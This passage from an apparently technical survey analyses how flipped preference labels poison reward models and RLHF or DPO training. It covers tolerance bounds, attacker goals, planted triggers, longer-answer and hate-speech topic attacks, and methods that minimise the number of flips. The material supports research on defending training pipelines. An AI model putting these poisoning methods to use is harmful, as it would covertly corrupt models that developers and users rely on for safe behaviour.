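| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Robust regression has a matching result. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, consider labels that an attacker can change while the inputs stay fixed. They ask how many false labels it takes to push the estimated weights to infinity. For a very broad class of estimators, the answer is at most

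$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-\mathcal N+1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the largest number of inputs that fail to vary in some direction. In general position, $\mathcal N$ is d−1, and with 10, 900 and 1,000 features the bound is 496, 51 and 1. Each figure is one more than the tolerable number in the table. The two results answer slightly different questions, since weights can be unidentifiable without being infinite, but they have the same limit.

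Mizera and Müller show that some estimators reach this limit, including one based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. More familiar estimators can tolerate far fewer false labels, because their tolerance depends on how far each comparison varies as well as on how many vary. Suppose there is one feature, which differs by one unit in 19 comparisons and by 20 units in another. Based on the count alone, nine false labels are tolerable. But if the weight minimises the sum of absolute errors, one false label on the large comparison can make the weight arbitrarily large, because that comparison outweighs the other 19 combined. An attacker who can write the responses can create such a comparison.

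Real data are also unlikely to be in general position. In the example with 80 comparisons about A and 20 about B, the formula for general position would allow 49 corruptions, but only 20 comparisons vary in the direction of B, so the true limit is nine. Finding the worst direction is also hard. A complete search would consider every set of d−1 feature differences, and with 1,000 comparisons and ten features there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ such sets.

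Assuming exact labels makes the limit even more optimistic. Suppose the response with more B wins 15 of the 20 comparisons and each comparison has a single vote. Flipping six of those 15 votes is then enough to reverse the weight of B, because honest annotators already cast five votes the other way. The directional condition is best understood as a limit on what any method could achieve with unlimited repeated votes.

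### Few features can repair a sparse cut

In the example with two groups of 50 items, an attacker can hide the offset between the groups by rewriting 25 of the 2,500 pairs. Describing the items by ten shared features removes this weakness, because the pairs inside each group then depend on the same ten weights as the pairs between groups, and so help to determine the offset. If the items' feature vectors are otherwise unrelated, the largest set of pairs that do not differ along some common direction in feature space consists of the 45 pairs among ten items in one group. The attacker must then corrupt 1,228 pairs instead of 25.

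This protection depends on the assumption that those ten features determine the true reward. If the groups also differ in a way the features miss, the model will estimate the wrong offset with high confidence, even from unpoisoned data.

With honest labels, shared features also reduce the amount of data needed. Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, prove that a good ranking of n items takes on the order of α log α compared pairs instead of n log n, where α, the number of "independent items", is usually much smaller than n.

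When annotators rank several responses at once, the majority argument still works if it counts whole rankings instead of pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but their feature differences span at most eight dimensions, so the pairs can't be in general position if the model has more than eight features. Suppose there are 1,000 rankings of nine responses with otherwise unrelated features, and 900 features. A ranking fails to vary in a direction only if all eight of its independent differences have zero component along it, so at most 112 rankings can fail to vary in the same direction. The model can then tolerate 443 corrupted rankings, compared with 50 corrupted comparisons for 1,000 separate pairs. Longer lists let an attacker add more false pairs per label, but they also give honest annotators more ways to contradict the attacker. This calculation assumes exact log-odds for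 every pair in a list, which a single ranking doesn't provide.

### Item scores combined with features

Some models keep a free score for each item and add features to it. In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022), item i has the score $\alpha_i+x_i^\top\beta$, where $x_i^\top\beta$ is the part that the features explain and $\alpha_i$ is the rest. Fang and colleagues note that free scores can absorb any feature that stays the same from one comparison to the next, so the model needs a further constraint. The 2022 paper requires the $\alpha_i$ to be orthogonal to the features. In the three-item example, detail then fully explains the scores 1.10, 0 and −1.10, with a weight of log 3.

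With exact labels, such a model tolerates no more corruption than the graph alone. The two parts together can still produce any set of scores, so the attacker can shift one side of a sparse cut. The features help explain the scores but don't protect them unless something, such as a penalty on its size, keeps the free part small.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) adds features of the comparison itself, such as which team played at home. Preference data have similar features, such as which response the annotator saw first. With n+1 items and p such features, the parameters are identifiable if the combined design matrix has rank n+p. In Yan's simulations, when the model ignored an advantage for one side, the estimated scores remained inaccurate even as the number of items grew. Omitting a relevant feature can therefore distort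 the scores even when no labels are poisoned, but each added feature gives an attacker more directions to choose from.

### More parameters than comparisons

When a linear model has at least as many features as comparisons and the feature differences are linearly independent, the model can fit any set of labels exactly. Every comparison then has leverage 1, and a false label is consistent with the rest of the data. The chain of items discussed earlier, with one exact label for each pair, is the simplest case.

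An extra assumption about the true reward can restore the guarantee. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) assumes that only a few of many features affect the outcomes, and then needs a rank condition only for small sets of features. The same assumption helps against corruption. If at most s features have nonzero weights, two candidate sets of weights differ in at most 2s of them, so the attacker can use only directions with at most 2s nonzero entries. If the data are in general position for every set of 2s features, the limit becomes

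$$m<\frac{N-2s+1}{2}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and ten relevant features, the model can tolerate 490 corruptions even if there are 10,000 candidate features. However, this requires finding the sparse weights that agree with the most labels, which is a hard search problem. It also assumes that the true reward depends on only ten features.

A more common form of regularisation adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the total loss, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Flipping m labels can move the weights by at most m/λ times the length of the longest feature difference among the flipped comparisons, but the penalty doesn't identify the true weights. If every comparison varies in a separate direction, a flipped label still reverses the order of its own pair, though with a smaller gap. Li and Xu make the related point that when some set of weights can fit the labels perfectly, the size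 of the estimate along directions in which the likelihood keeps improving indefinitely depends mainly on the regulariser rather than the data.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. When the weights start at zero, gradient descent first moves them in directions that many comparisons share, and it takes longer to fit a label whose comparison lies in a direction of its own. Early stopping can therefore protect against an isolated false label, but it does little against many coordinated ones, because they also share a direction.

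### When training changes the features

All these counts assume that the feature differences are fixed. In a neural reward model, gradient differences take their place, with one dimension per trainable parameter. The reward models in the influence-function experiments by Min, Lee and colleagues had 42 million trainable parameters and were trained on 15,000 comparisons. If the gradient differences are linearly independent, the directional condition allows no corrupted labels. If training had instead adjusted only a final layer with 4,096 inputs, and the data were in general position, the limit would have been 5,452 corrupted labels.

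Neither number is a realistic threshold for such a model. The condition covers every direction, including ones in which ordinary training would hardly move the model, so counting all 42 million dimensions may make the model look more fragile than it is. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If so, a reward model may behave as if it had far fewer features than parameters. No theorem yet converts that smaller number into a poison rate that a neural reward model can tolerate.

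Training can also change which comparisons contain responses that differ along a given direction. Suppose training drives $b_2$ to zero in the earlier network with the reward $a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. Two responses that differ only in $x_2$ then have the same learned feature, so honest comparisons between them can't correct the weight $a$. Poisoned data can also lead the network to learn a feature that is absent from the honest data. A trigger is the extreme case, because only the responses in poisoned comparisons differ in it. A developer who freezes the embedding can calculate its covariance matrix before training and collect more labels where coverage is poor. If the whole network is trainable, the calculation applies only to the current parameters, and the poorly covered directions may change during training.

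## What does an attacker want from a reward function?

An attacker who poisons a ranking wants to change the order of the listed items, while one who poisons a reward model usually wants to change what a language model writes after training on the reward model's scores. Two reward functions can put the labelled responses in the same order and still train very different language models. The order of the labelled responses can therefore be a poor measure of how an attack affects the language model's answers.

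### From positions to behaviour

Ma and colleagues give a simple condition for a successful attack on a ranking. If the attacker wants item $i_0$ to come first, the attack succeeds when $u_i\le u_{i_0}$ for every other item $i$. They acknowledge that attackers may have other aims, such as demoting a rival, but those are just as easy to check because every item the attacker cares about is on the list.

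A reward model doesn't produce a final list, and attackers have more to choose from.

| Aim | Prompts affected | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Promote or demote a response | Those it could answer | Its reward rises or falls relative to the alternatives |
| Favour a property | All | Responses with the property, such as length, gain reward |
| Corrupt a topic | Those on the topic | Worse answers outscore better ones |
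| Plant a trigger | Those with the trigger | Any of the above, but only when the trigger is present |
| Impose a target policy | All | Reward gaps take the values the attacker chose |
| Degrade the scores | All | Rewards become less useful, in no particular direction |

The attacker's goal closest to rank aggregation is promoting a response. Another goal is to plant a trigger, and the most ambitious kind is a universal one, which elicits harmful answers to any request. An attacker may also have a target policy, an idea that comes from reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes earlier research in that field on attackers who falsify rewards, actions or the environment to mislead the learned policy. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* instead starts from a target reward function and looks for the fewest flipped labels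 that would lead training to it.

### Reward functions that train the same policy

A policy is the set of probabilities that a language model gives to each response to each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$, and shows that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy. In the closed form for that policy, adding $f(x)$ multiplies both $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the normalising term $Z(x)$ by the same factor for every response to a prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

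Under the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the prompt. An attacker with a target policy therefore succeeds with any reward function that differs from the target's only by such a term. Comparing the values of the poisoned and target rewards directly could make a complete success look like a failure.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes a wider equivalence for ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no penalty for departing from a reference model. In that setting, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Potential shaping does too. It assigns a value to each state and adds the discounted change in that value to each step's reward. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state. For a language model the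 starting state is the prompt, so shaping plays the same role as f(x).

The scale of the rewards matters when training includes the KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β. Suppose two responses are equally likely before training, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy writes the higher-reward response 73% of the time, or 88% if all rewards double. An attacker could therefore push a language model further from its reference model by scaling up the rewards, without changing the order of any two responses. Developers often normalise rewards, which removes this effect.

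### Rank correlation can mislead in both directions

Spearman's rank correlation is a natural measure of damage to a ranking. It is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is less well suited to reward models, because an attack can succeed while the correlation stays at 1, and a harmless attack can bring it down to 0.

Suppose a prompt has five labelled responses with honest rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A sixth response, which no annotator has seen, contains an advertising slogan and has an honest reward of 0. False labels on other prompts teach the reward model to add 6 for the slogan. None of the five labelled responses contains it, so their rewards don't change and the rank correlation on them is 1. Before reinforcement learning, the language model gives each labelled response a probability of 19% and the sixth a probability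 of 5%. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the slogan in 0.3% of its answers under the honest rewards and in 55% under the poisoned rewards. Reinforcement learning scores the language model's own answers, so it can find a response with an inflated reward even if that response is nowhere in the labelled data.

A harmless change to the rewards can reorder the ranking. In the next example, the attacker lowers both rewards for the first prompt by 4. Each response starts with a probability of one half.

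| Prompt | Response | Honest reward | Poisoned reward | Final probability, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | −1 | 88% |
| 1 | B | 1 | −3 | 12% |
| 2 | C | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | D | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The order of all four responses changes from A, C, B, D to C, D, A, B, and the rank correlation is 0. But the two reward functions are equivalent, so the policy doesn't change.

Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this mistake, but reordering those responses can also be harmless. Suppose five equally likely responses have rewards of 5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attacker reverses the order of the last four. The rank correlation again drops to 0, but the optimal policy still writes the best response 97% of the time, and its average true reward falls by less than 0.001.

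Developers more often measure accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a very inaccurate reward model does. Training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the language model is likely to write all get similar rewards. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. For example, if a language model writes two responses equally often and the gap between their rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and this lower bound rises about 22-fold.

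Razin and colleagues study honest reward models, but their result suggests a poisoning attack that an accuracy test would miss. An attacker who wants only to degrade the scores could shrink the gaps between likely responses without reversing any of them. Normalising the rewards would undo a uniform shrinkage, but not one limited to the responses the language model tends to write. Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can train one language model well and another slowly, so the damage may depend on which language model the developer trains.

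### Promoting and demoting single responses

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that promote or demote a chosen response, which is the aim closest to rank aggregation. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the text. They measured success by the probability that the chosen response's reward is at least as high as that of a response drawn at random from the data distribution. For demotion, the attacker tries to make this probability low. They made the task hard by promoting the response that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

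Their language experiment targeted a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on harmlessness labels from a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons. With 0.3% of the labels flipped, or roughly 90, both promotion and demotion succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on test pairs barely changed.

That figure is the paper's most striking result, but it comes from a single training run, whereas the other experiments had five. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a peculiarity of the dataset, which has relatively few distinct prompts and responses. Many comparisons therefore contain responses identical or very similar to the target, so an attacker can corrupt a large share of the relevant comparisons but only a tiny share of the whole dataset.

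The measure of success also has a weakness, because it lets the randomly drawn response answer a different prompt from the target. Honest data don't determine the offset between two prompts, so some of the measured success could come from a higher offset for the target's prompt. A higher offset wouldn't change what a language model writes.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They trained a language model on the poisoned rewards and counted how often it chose the target response. It did so less than 1% of the time without poisoning, and 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time with 1%, 3% and 5% of pairs flipped. This is strong evidence that promotion can carry through to a trained language model. But the lowest poison rate they report for this test is 1%, and they picked the target at random instead of using the lowest-scoring response. The result at 0.3% therefore applies only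 to the reward model.

In other settings, promotion required far more false labels. The table shows the best result for each and gives the poison rate as a share of pairs.

| Task | Poison rate | Promotion success |
|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product recommendations, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
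| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | almost 50% |

An attacker needed twice as many false labels to make promotion always succeed against the linear model as against the neural network. On honest data, the neural network fitted 100% of the training labels and the linear model fitted 92.3%, though they were almost equally accurate on new pairs. This agrees with the earlier counting argument that honest labels can't outweigh a false one when a model is flexible enough to fit every label.

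Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tasks. For Hopper, demotion succeeded almost every time with only 1% of pairs flipped. In the robot tasks, attackers who didn't know the reward model's architecture did about as well as those who did. Success fell slowly as attackers saw less of the dataset.

Wu and colleagues also prove that an attacker can estimate success from a sample of N responses instead of the whole distribution, with error ε and failure probability γ, if N exceeds

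$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right),$$

where d is the dimension of the class of reward functions. With ten dimensions, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, this requires about 700,000 responses. The theorem can't explain the results for a neural network with seven billion parameters and 30,000 comparisons.

### Longer answers

An attacker may want a reward function to favour a property of answers, such as length. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RankPoison, an attack designed to make a language model write longer answers without making it less safe. Providers often charge by length, so longer answers would cost users more money, and an attack that left safety intact would be harder to notice.

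The experiments used LLaMA-7B for both the reward model and the language model, with harmlessness labels from a larger version of the same safety dataset. The attack flipped the labels on 5% of the pairs to favour longer responses. A cruder attack, run for comparison, flipped the same number of randomly chosen labels in the same direction.

| Measure | No poison | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
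| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answer longer than the unpoisoned model's | | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average, yet the poisoned reward model scored the longer of two test responses higher only half the time. A developer who saw only the second figure would conclude that the model was indifferent to length. Poisoning randomly chosen labels shows even more clearly that accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's effect. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.92% to 69.86%, while harmful answers nearly doubled.

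Wang and colleagues also planted a trigger meant to lengthen answers only when a question began with "How". The poisoned language model wrote a longer answer than the unpoisoned one for 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it. The effect on safety was quite different from what the reward model's accuracy would suggest.

| Questions | Safety accuracy, no poison | Safety accuracy, poisoned | Harmful answers, no poison | Harmful answers, poisoned |
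|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning with "How" | 71.0% | 60.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| All others | 69.7% | 70.1% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

Accuracy fell sharply on questions with the trigger, but harmful answers hardly increased there. On the other questions, accuracy rose slightly and harmful answers became much more common. The paper gives one figure per condition and no range across repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, we would expect this pattern if accuracy on labelled pairs is a poor guide to the answers that reinforcement learning favours.

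With 1% of pairs flipped, both versions of the attack produced longer answers for fewer than half of the prompts, and Wang and colleagues put the minimum effective rate for RankPoison at 3%. The main result held with LLaMA-13B, where 73.7% of answers were longer, and with another dataset, where 69.1% were. The figure was only 50.2% with OPT-6.7B, an older open model, but that model was a poor test of safety training because 41% of its answers were harmful even without poisoning. RankPoison could also change a property other than length. Flipping 5% of labels in favour of exclamation marks raised their frequency in the language model's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

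RankPoison assumes an attacker who can see the whole preference dataset. It also uses a reward model trained on clean data, which an attacker might not have. The attack worked just as well with a separate safety classifier in place of that model, and produced longer answers for 75.7% of prompts.

A stronger effect on the reward model didn't always mean a stronger effect on the language model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two or three passes over the data. The one-pass model had the strongest preference for long responses, but the language model trained on it wrote the shortest answers. More reinforcement learning with the same reward model made answers longer. Wu, Hong and colleagues found a similar gap with DPO, where models learned nearly all the false preferences but seldom acted on them.

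### Corrupting one topic

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider an attacker who controls the software a developer uses for training. The developer wants a language model to produce less hate speech, and the platform secretly flips only the labels on that topic. This attacker has much more access than a dishonest annotator and doesn't need to add any text.

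The dataset had 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech. The researchers flipped 25% to 100% of the labels on those comparisons, or 6% to 25% of all pairs. They trained reward models based on two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured their accuracy on general test pairs.

| Labels flipped on the topic | Share of all pairs | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
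|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than seven points even though every label on the topic was false, but accuracy on the topic itself may have fallen much further. If a quarter of the test pairs were also about hate speech and the whole drop came from those pairs, DistilBERT's accuracy on the topic would have fallen from about 66% to 39%, which is worse than guessing.

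Entezami and Naseh also report that the poisoned reward models gave higher rewards than the clean ones to a set of texts related to hate speech. They infer that the poisoned models encourage such texts, but this doesn't follow from the rewards alone, because two separately trained reward models can have different offsets. A smaller or reversed gap in reward between harmless and hateful responses to the same prompt would be better evidence.

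Their test of trained language models is sounder, since the same clean reward model scored all the answers. They trained three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters. Training on poisoned rewards tended to lower the scores the clean model gave, though not consistently. The drop was clearest when all the labels on the topic were false, but flipping a quarter of them was enough for a visible shift. The largest language model's answers scored close to zero, which the researchers interpret as lower quality.

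Entezami and Naseh compare distributions of reward instead of counting hateful answers, so it is unclear how much more hate speech the attack caused. The clean reward model that scored the answers was right on only about two thirds of test pairs. They recommend a large human evaluation, and note that they used small models and didn't tune the training settings extensively. They also warn that the effect depends heavily on the dataset and can't be fully predicted without analysing it. Their experiment supports the claim that false labels on one topic can affect a language model's answers, but it doesn't show that the damage stays within that topic.

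## How many labels must change to install a chosen reward function?

The number of labels an attacker must change depends on how strongly the honest labels oppose the reward function the attacker wants, so no single poison rate applies to every case. Theorists can calculate this number for linear rewards with a fixed embedding. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* finds the smallest change to the labels that works, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a minimum number of flips for DPO. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) counts the comparisons an attacker would have to add rather than relabel. All three papers consider only pairwise comparisons.

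### The push from the honest labels

Suppose label i belongs to a comparison with feature difference $v_i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ† be the weights of the target reward function. One vector links the three results:

$$g=\sum_i\big(y_i-\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}v_i)\big)\,v_i.$$

If training started at θ†, the honest labels would push the weights in the direction g. Training settles at θ† only if the attacker cancels this push. Changing label i by $c_i$ changes the push by $c_iv_i$, as in the earlier calculation for a flipped label, so the attacker needs

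$$\sum_i c_iv_i=-g.$$

Take three responses A, B and C with features (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The feature differences are (1, 0) for A and B, (0, 1) for B and C, and their sum, (1, 1), for A and C. Each pair has 210 labels, and the honest weights are both log 2. The attacker wants both weights to be −log 2, which reverses the order. The honest push is then (196, 196).

| Labels | A preferred to B | B preferred to C | A preferred to C | Labels changed |
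|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 140 | 140 | 168 | 0 |
| Direct attack | 70 | 70 | 42 | 266 |
| Cheapest attack | 112 | 112 | 0 | 224 |

The direct attack gives each pair the win rate that the target weights predict. But flipping one A–C label has the same effect on the weights as flipping one A–B label and one B–C label. The attack that produces the same reward function with the fewest flips therefore changes every label that favours A over C, and only 28 labels on each of the other pairs.

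The attack that changes fewer labels leaves more evidence. In the poisoned data, small majorities still prefer A to B and B to C, while everyone prefers C to A, and no Bradley–Terry model fits that pattern. A developer with many labels per pair could notice the poor fit, but with one label per pair, the pattern would look much like ordinary disagreement.

### The cheapest change of labels

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* proves that finding the smallest attack is a convex problem if each label can take any value between 0 and 1. A fractional label is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. If the attack's size is the number of changed labels, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the data and the embedding, that training reaches the exact minimum, and that the feature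 difference of any new pair is a combination of those in the data.

The saving comes from label changes that cancel out. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. The projection P = V⁺V removes the part of a list of label changes that has no effect on the fitted weights. If $c^0$ is any attack that reaches the target, the cheapest attack costs at least

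$$\frac{\lVert Pc^0\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pc^0\rVert_\infty},$$

which is the sum of the squared changes after the projection, divided by the largest of them. If the projected changes keep every label between 0 and 1, the attacker can also use them directly, at a cost of $\lVert Pc^0\rVert_1$. In the example, these bounds are 196 and 261, and the true minimum is 224. If the projected changes push some label out of range, the upper bound mixes them with the original attack until every label is back in range. An attack that already uses only zeros and ones leaves no room for mixing, so the upper bound is then just the original cost.

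P removes more of an attack when there are few features and many comparisons. V has at most d independent rows, so P keeps at most d of the N dimensions in which labels can change. If the feature differences point in unrelated directions, P keeps about d/N of an attack's squared length. After projection, an attack with m flips then has a total label change of at most about $\sqrt{md}$. With 100,000 comparisons, 100 features and 10,000 flips, that is about 1,000, a tenth of the original total. This rough calculation ignores the limits on each label.

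The paper also proves that adding features can't reduce the number of label changes needed to install a given target, provided the larger set can represent everything the smaller one can. If the three feature differences in the example were independent, the attacker would have to match each pair's win rate separately, and all 266 changes would be necessary. Installing a complete reward function means controlling every weight, so each new feature adds a condition. This is consistent with the earlier result that a model with more features tolerates fewer corrupted comparisons, because that result concerns an attacker who only wants to make the true reward unidentifiable. Such an attacker needs just one poorly covered direction, and more features provide more candidates.

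### How much the method saved

The researchers first tested the method on random features, with labels that all agreed before the attack. One attack flipped each label with 10% probability. The other adapted RankPoison, which made language models write longer answers, to raise the reward for one feature instead. In both cases, the method began to save flips once there were about five comparisons per feature. The lower bound and $\lVert Pc^0\rVert_1$ differed by a factor of three to four, and the method's flip counts fell between them whenever $\lVert Pc^0\rVert_1$ was below the original attack's flip count.

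Real labels are whole votes, so the researchers had to round the solution to whole numbers. With one label per pair and a large enough dataset, rounding changed the model's predicted preferences by about a tenth as much as the attack did. More labels per pair reduced this error but had little effect on how many labels the attack had to change.

They then trained language models with DPO, adjusting all the weights even though the theory assumes a fixed embedding. RankPoison flipped 5% of the pairs, and they used the method to look for a smaller set of flips that could replace those. The last two columns show how much longer the answers were than those of an unpoisoned model.

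| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, RankPoison | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA-2-13B | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA-2-7B | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, LLaMA-2-13B | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, LLaMA-2-7B | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
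| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The saving grew with the number of comparisons per feature across all six cases, as the theory predicts. On a smaller dataset with fewer training comparisons than features, there was no saving. The largest saving was modest, and the attack still had to flip about 3.5% of the pairs.

The reduced attack didn't always preserve the effect. In the last row, 30% fewer flips meant half as much extra length, a drop much larger than the standard errors. The drops for the two LLaMA models on HH-RLHF could be due to chance. Running RankPoison with the same reduced number of flips would show whether choosing the flips by linear programming helped, but the published comparison doesn't include that run.

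### When training also changes the embedding

With a trainable embedding, several reward functions may fit the poisoned labels equally well, so whether training reaches the attacker's target depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* therefore studies the minimum number of labels that must change to make the target one possible result of training. If the attacker knows an embedding that can express the target, solving the linear program with that embedding gives an upper bound on this number.

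The worst case for the developer is an embedding in which each pair's feature difference is proportional to its reward gap under the target. The attacker then has to satisfy only one equation, which requires the sum of the label changes, each multiplied by its pair's target reward gap, to equal the same sum for an attack that works. One flip on a pair with a large gap can therefore replace many flips on pairs with small gaps.

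This worst case gives a lower bound on how many labels must change to make the target possible. An attack may need to change more in practice, because the network may have no parameter setting that produces such an embedding, or training may not find one that exists. The researchers call the result conservative and suggest studying embeddings that can change only by a limited amount.

### A minimum number of flips

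*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers whole flips and DPO with log-linear policies. The training loss includes a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, for moving the weights away from those of the reference model. Let g† be the gradient of this loss at the target weights, computed on clean data. To make the gradient at the target zero, the attacker needs at least

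$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. The proof is short. The paper assumes that every response has a feature vector of length at most 1, so no feature difference is longer than 2. A flip shifts the gradient by β times the feature difference, or at most 2β, and the shifts must add up to −g†. If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length ε, the minimum is $(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. The trained weights then lie within ε/m of the target, where m measures how strongly the loss curves upwards.

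For a linear reward model without a penalty, the same argument works with g in place of g† and β equal to 1. In the example, g has length about 277 and the longest feature difference is √2, so the attacker needs at least 196 flips. The smallest successful attack uses 224 flips, because there are only 168 A–C labels to flip and flipping other labels is less efficient. If we scale the features to have length at most 1 and use the general limit of 2 on the length of a feature difference, the lower bound falls to 98. The attacker can reach the bound only if there are enough labels whose feature differences all point in the right direction and have the maximum length.

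The features in the researchers' own tests didn't meet the assumption about length. With β = 1, the largest shift from one flip was 3.47, above the assumed maximum of 2, so a bound for those features would have to divide by 3.47.

The paper also notes that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed gradient. But the gradient also depends on β. The honest labels' contribution to g† contains the same factor β, which cancels in the bound, although β still affects the predicted probabilities. Only the penalty's contribution clearly makes the bound grow as β shrinks.

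### Can the attacker reach the target at all?

If the attacker can change labels by fractional amounts, they can always reach a target that the reward model can represent by setting each pair's win rate to the one the target predicts. If they can only flip whole labels, there may be no combination of flips that reaches the target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* states without proof that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

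Suppose there is a single feature, and four possible flips would shift the gradient by 3, 5, 8 and 9. The attacker can produce a total shift of 12 by choosing 3 and 9, but no selection gives 10. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. If fractional changes were allowed, the attacker could produce 10 by combining the full shift of 9 with a third of the shift of 3.

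This hardness offers little protection, because it concerns the worst cases and an attacker usually needs only an approximate solution. Rounding the linear program can provide one when there are many comparisons. The paper itself gives two search algorithms, a slow one for small datasets and a fast greedy one for attacks that flip few labels.

Developers can get more use from the paper's certificates, which prove that no attack with K or fewer flips can reach the target. Let B be the longest gradient shift from one flip, and μ the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. The attack is impossible if

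$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The sum of K shifts can have length KB if they all point the same way, but at most $\sqrt K B$ if they are at right angles to each other. Suppose each shift has length at most 1 and the attacker must cancel a gradient of length 10. The certificate then shows that the attacker needs at least 10 flips if μ is 1, 19 if μ is 0.263, and 100 if μ is 0. A second certificate rules out the attack if $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt K$ times the largest singular value of the matrix of shifts.

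Both certificates work in one direction only, so an attack may still be impossible if the inequality fails. The first certificate is also sensitive to near-duplicates, because one pair of almost parallel shifts makes μ close to 1 for the whole dataset. Each certificate covers only one target reward function, so the developer has to guess which one the attacker wants.

### Tests on Stanford Human Preferences

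The researchers trained a log-linear DPO model on 20,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public preference dataset, using 768 features from a frozen language model. They first chose a set of label flips, then defined the target as the combined effect of those flips. Every target was therefore reachable, and the experiments tested whether the algorithms could find a hidden solution.

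In one test with 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven hidden flips. The clean and attacked policies were about 0.224 apart, while in the related tests the attacked policy was about 0.012 from the target policy. In a larger test with 401 comparisons and ten hidden flips, the greedy algorithm found more of the right flips in a subset whose gradient shifts were less alike (μ = 0.263) than in a random subset (μ = 0.807).

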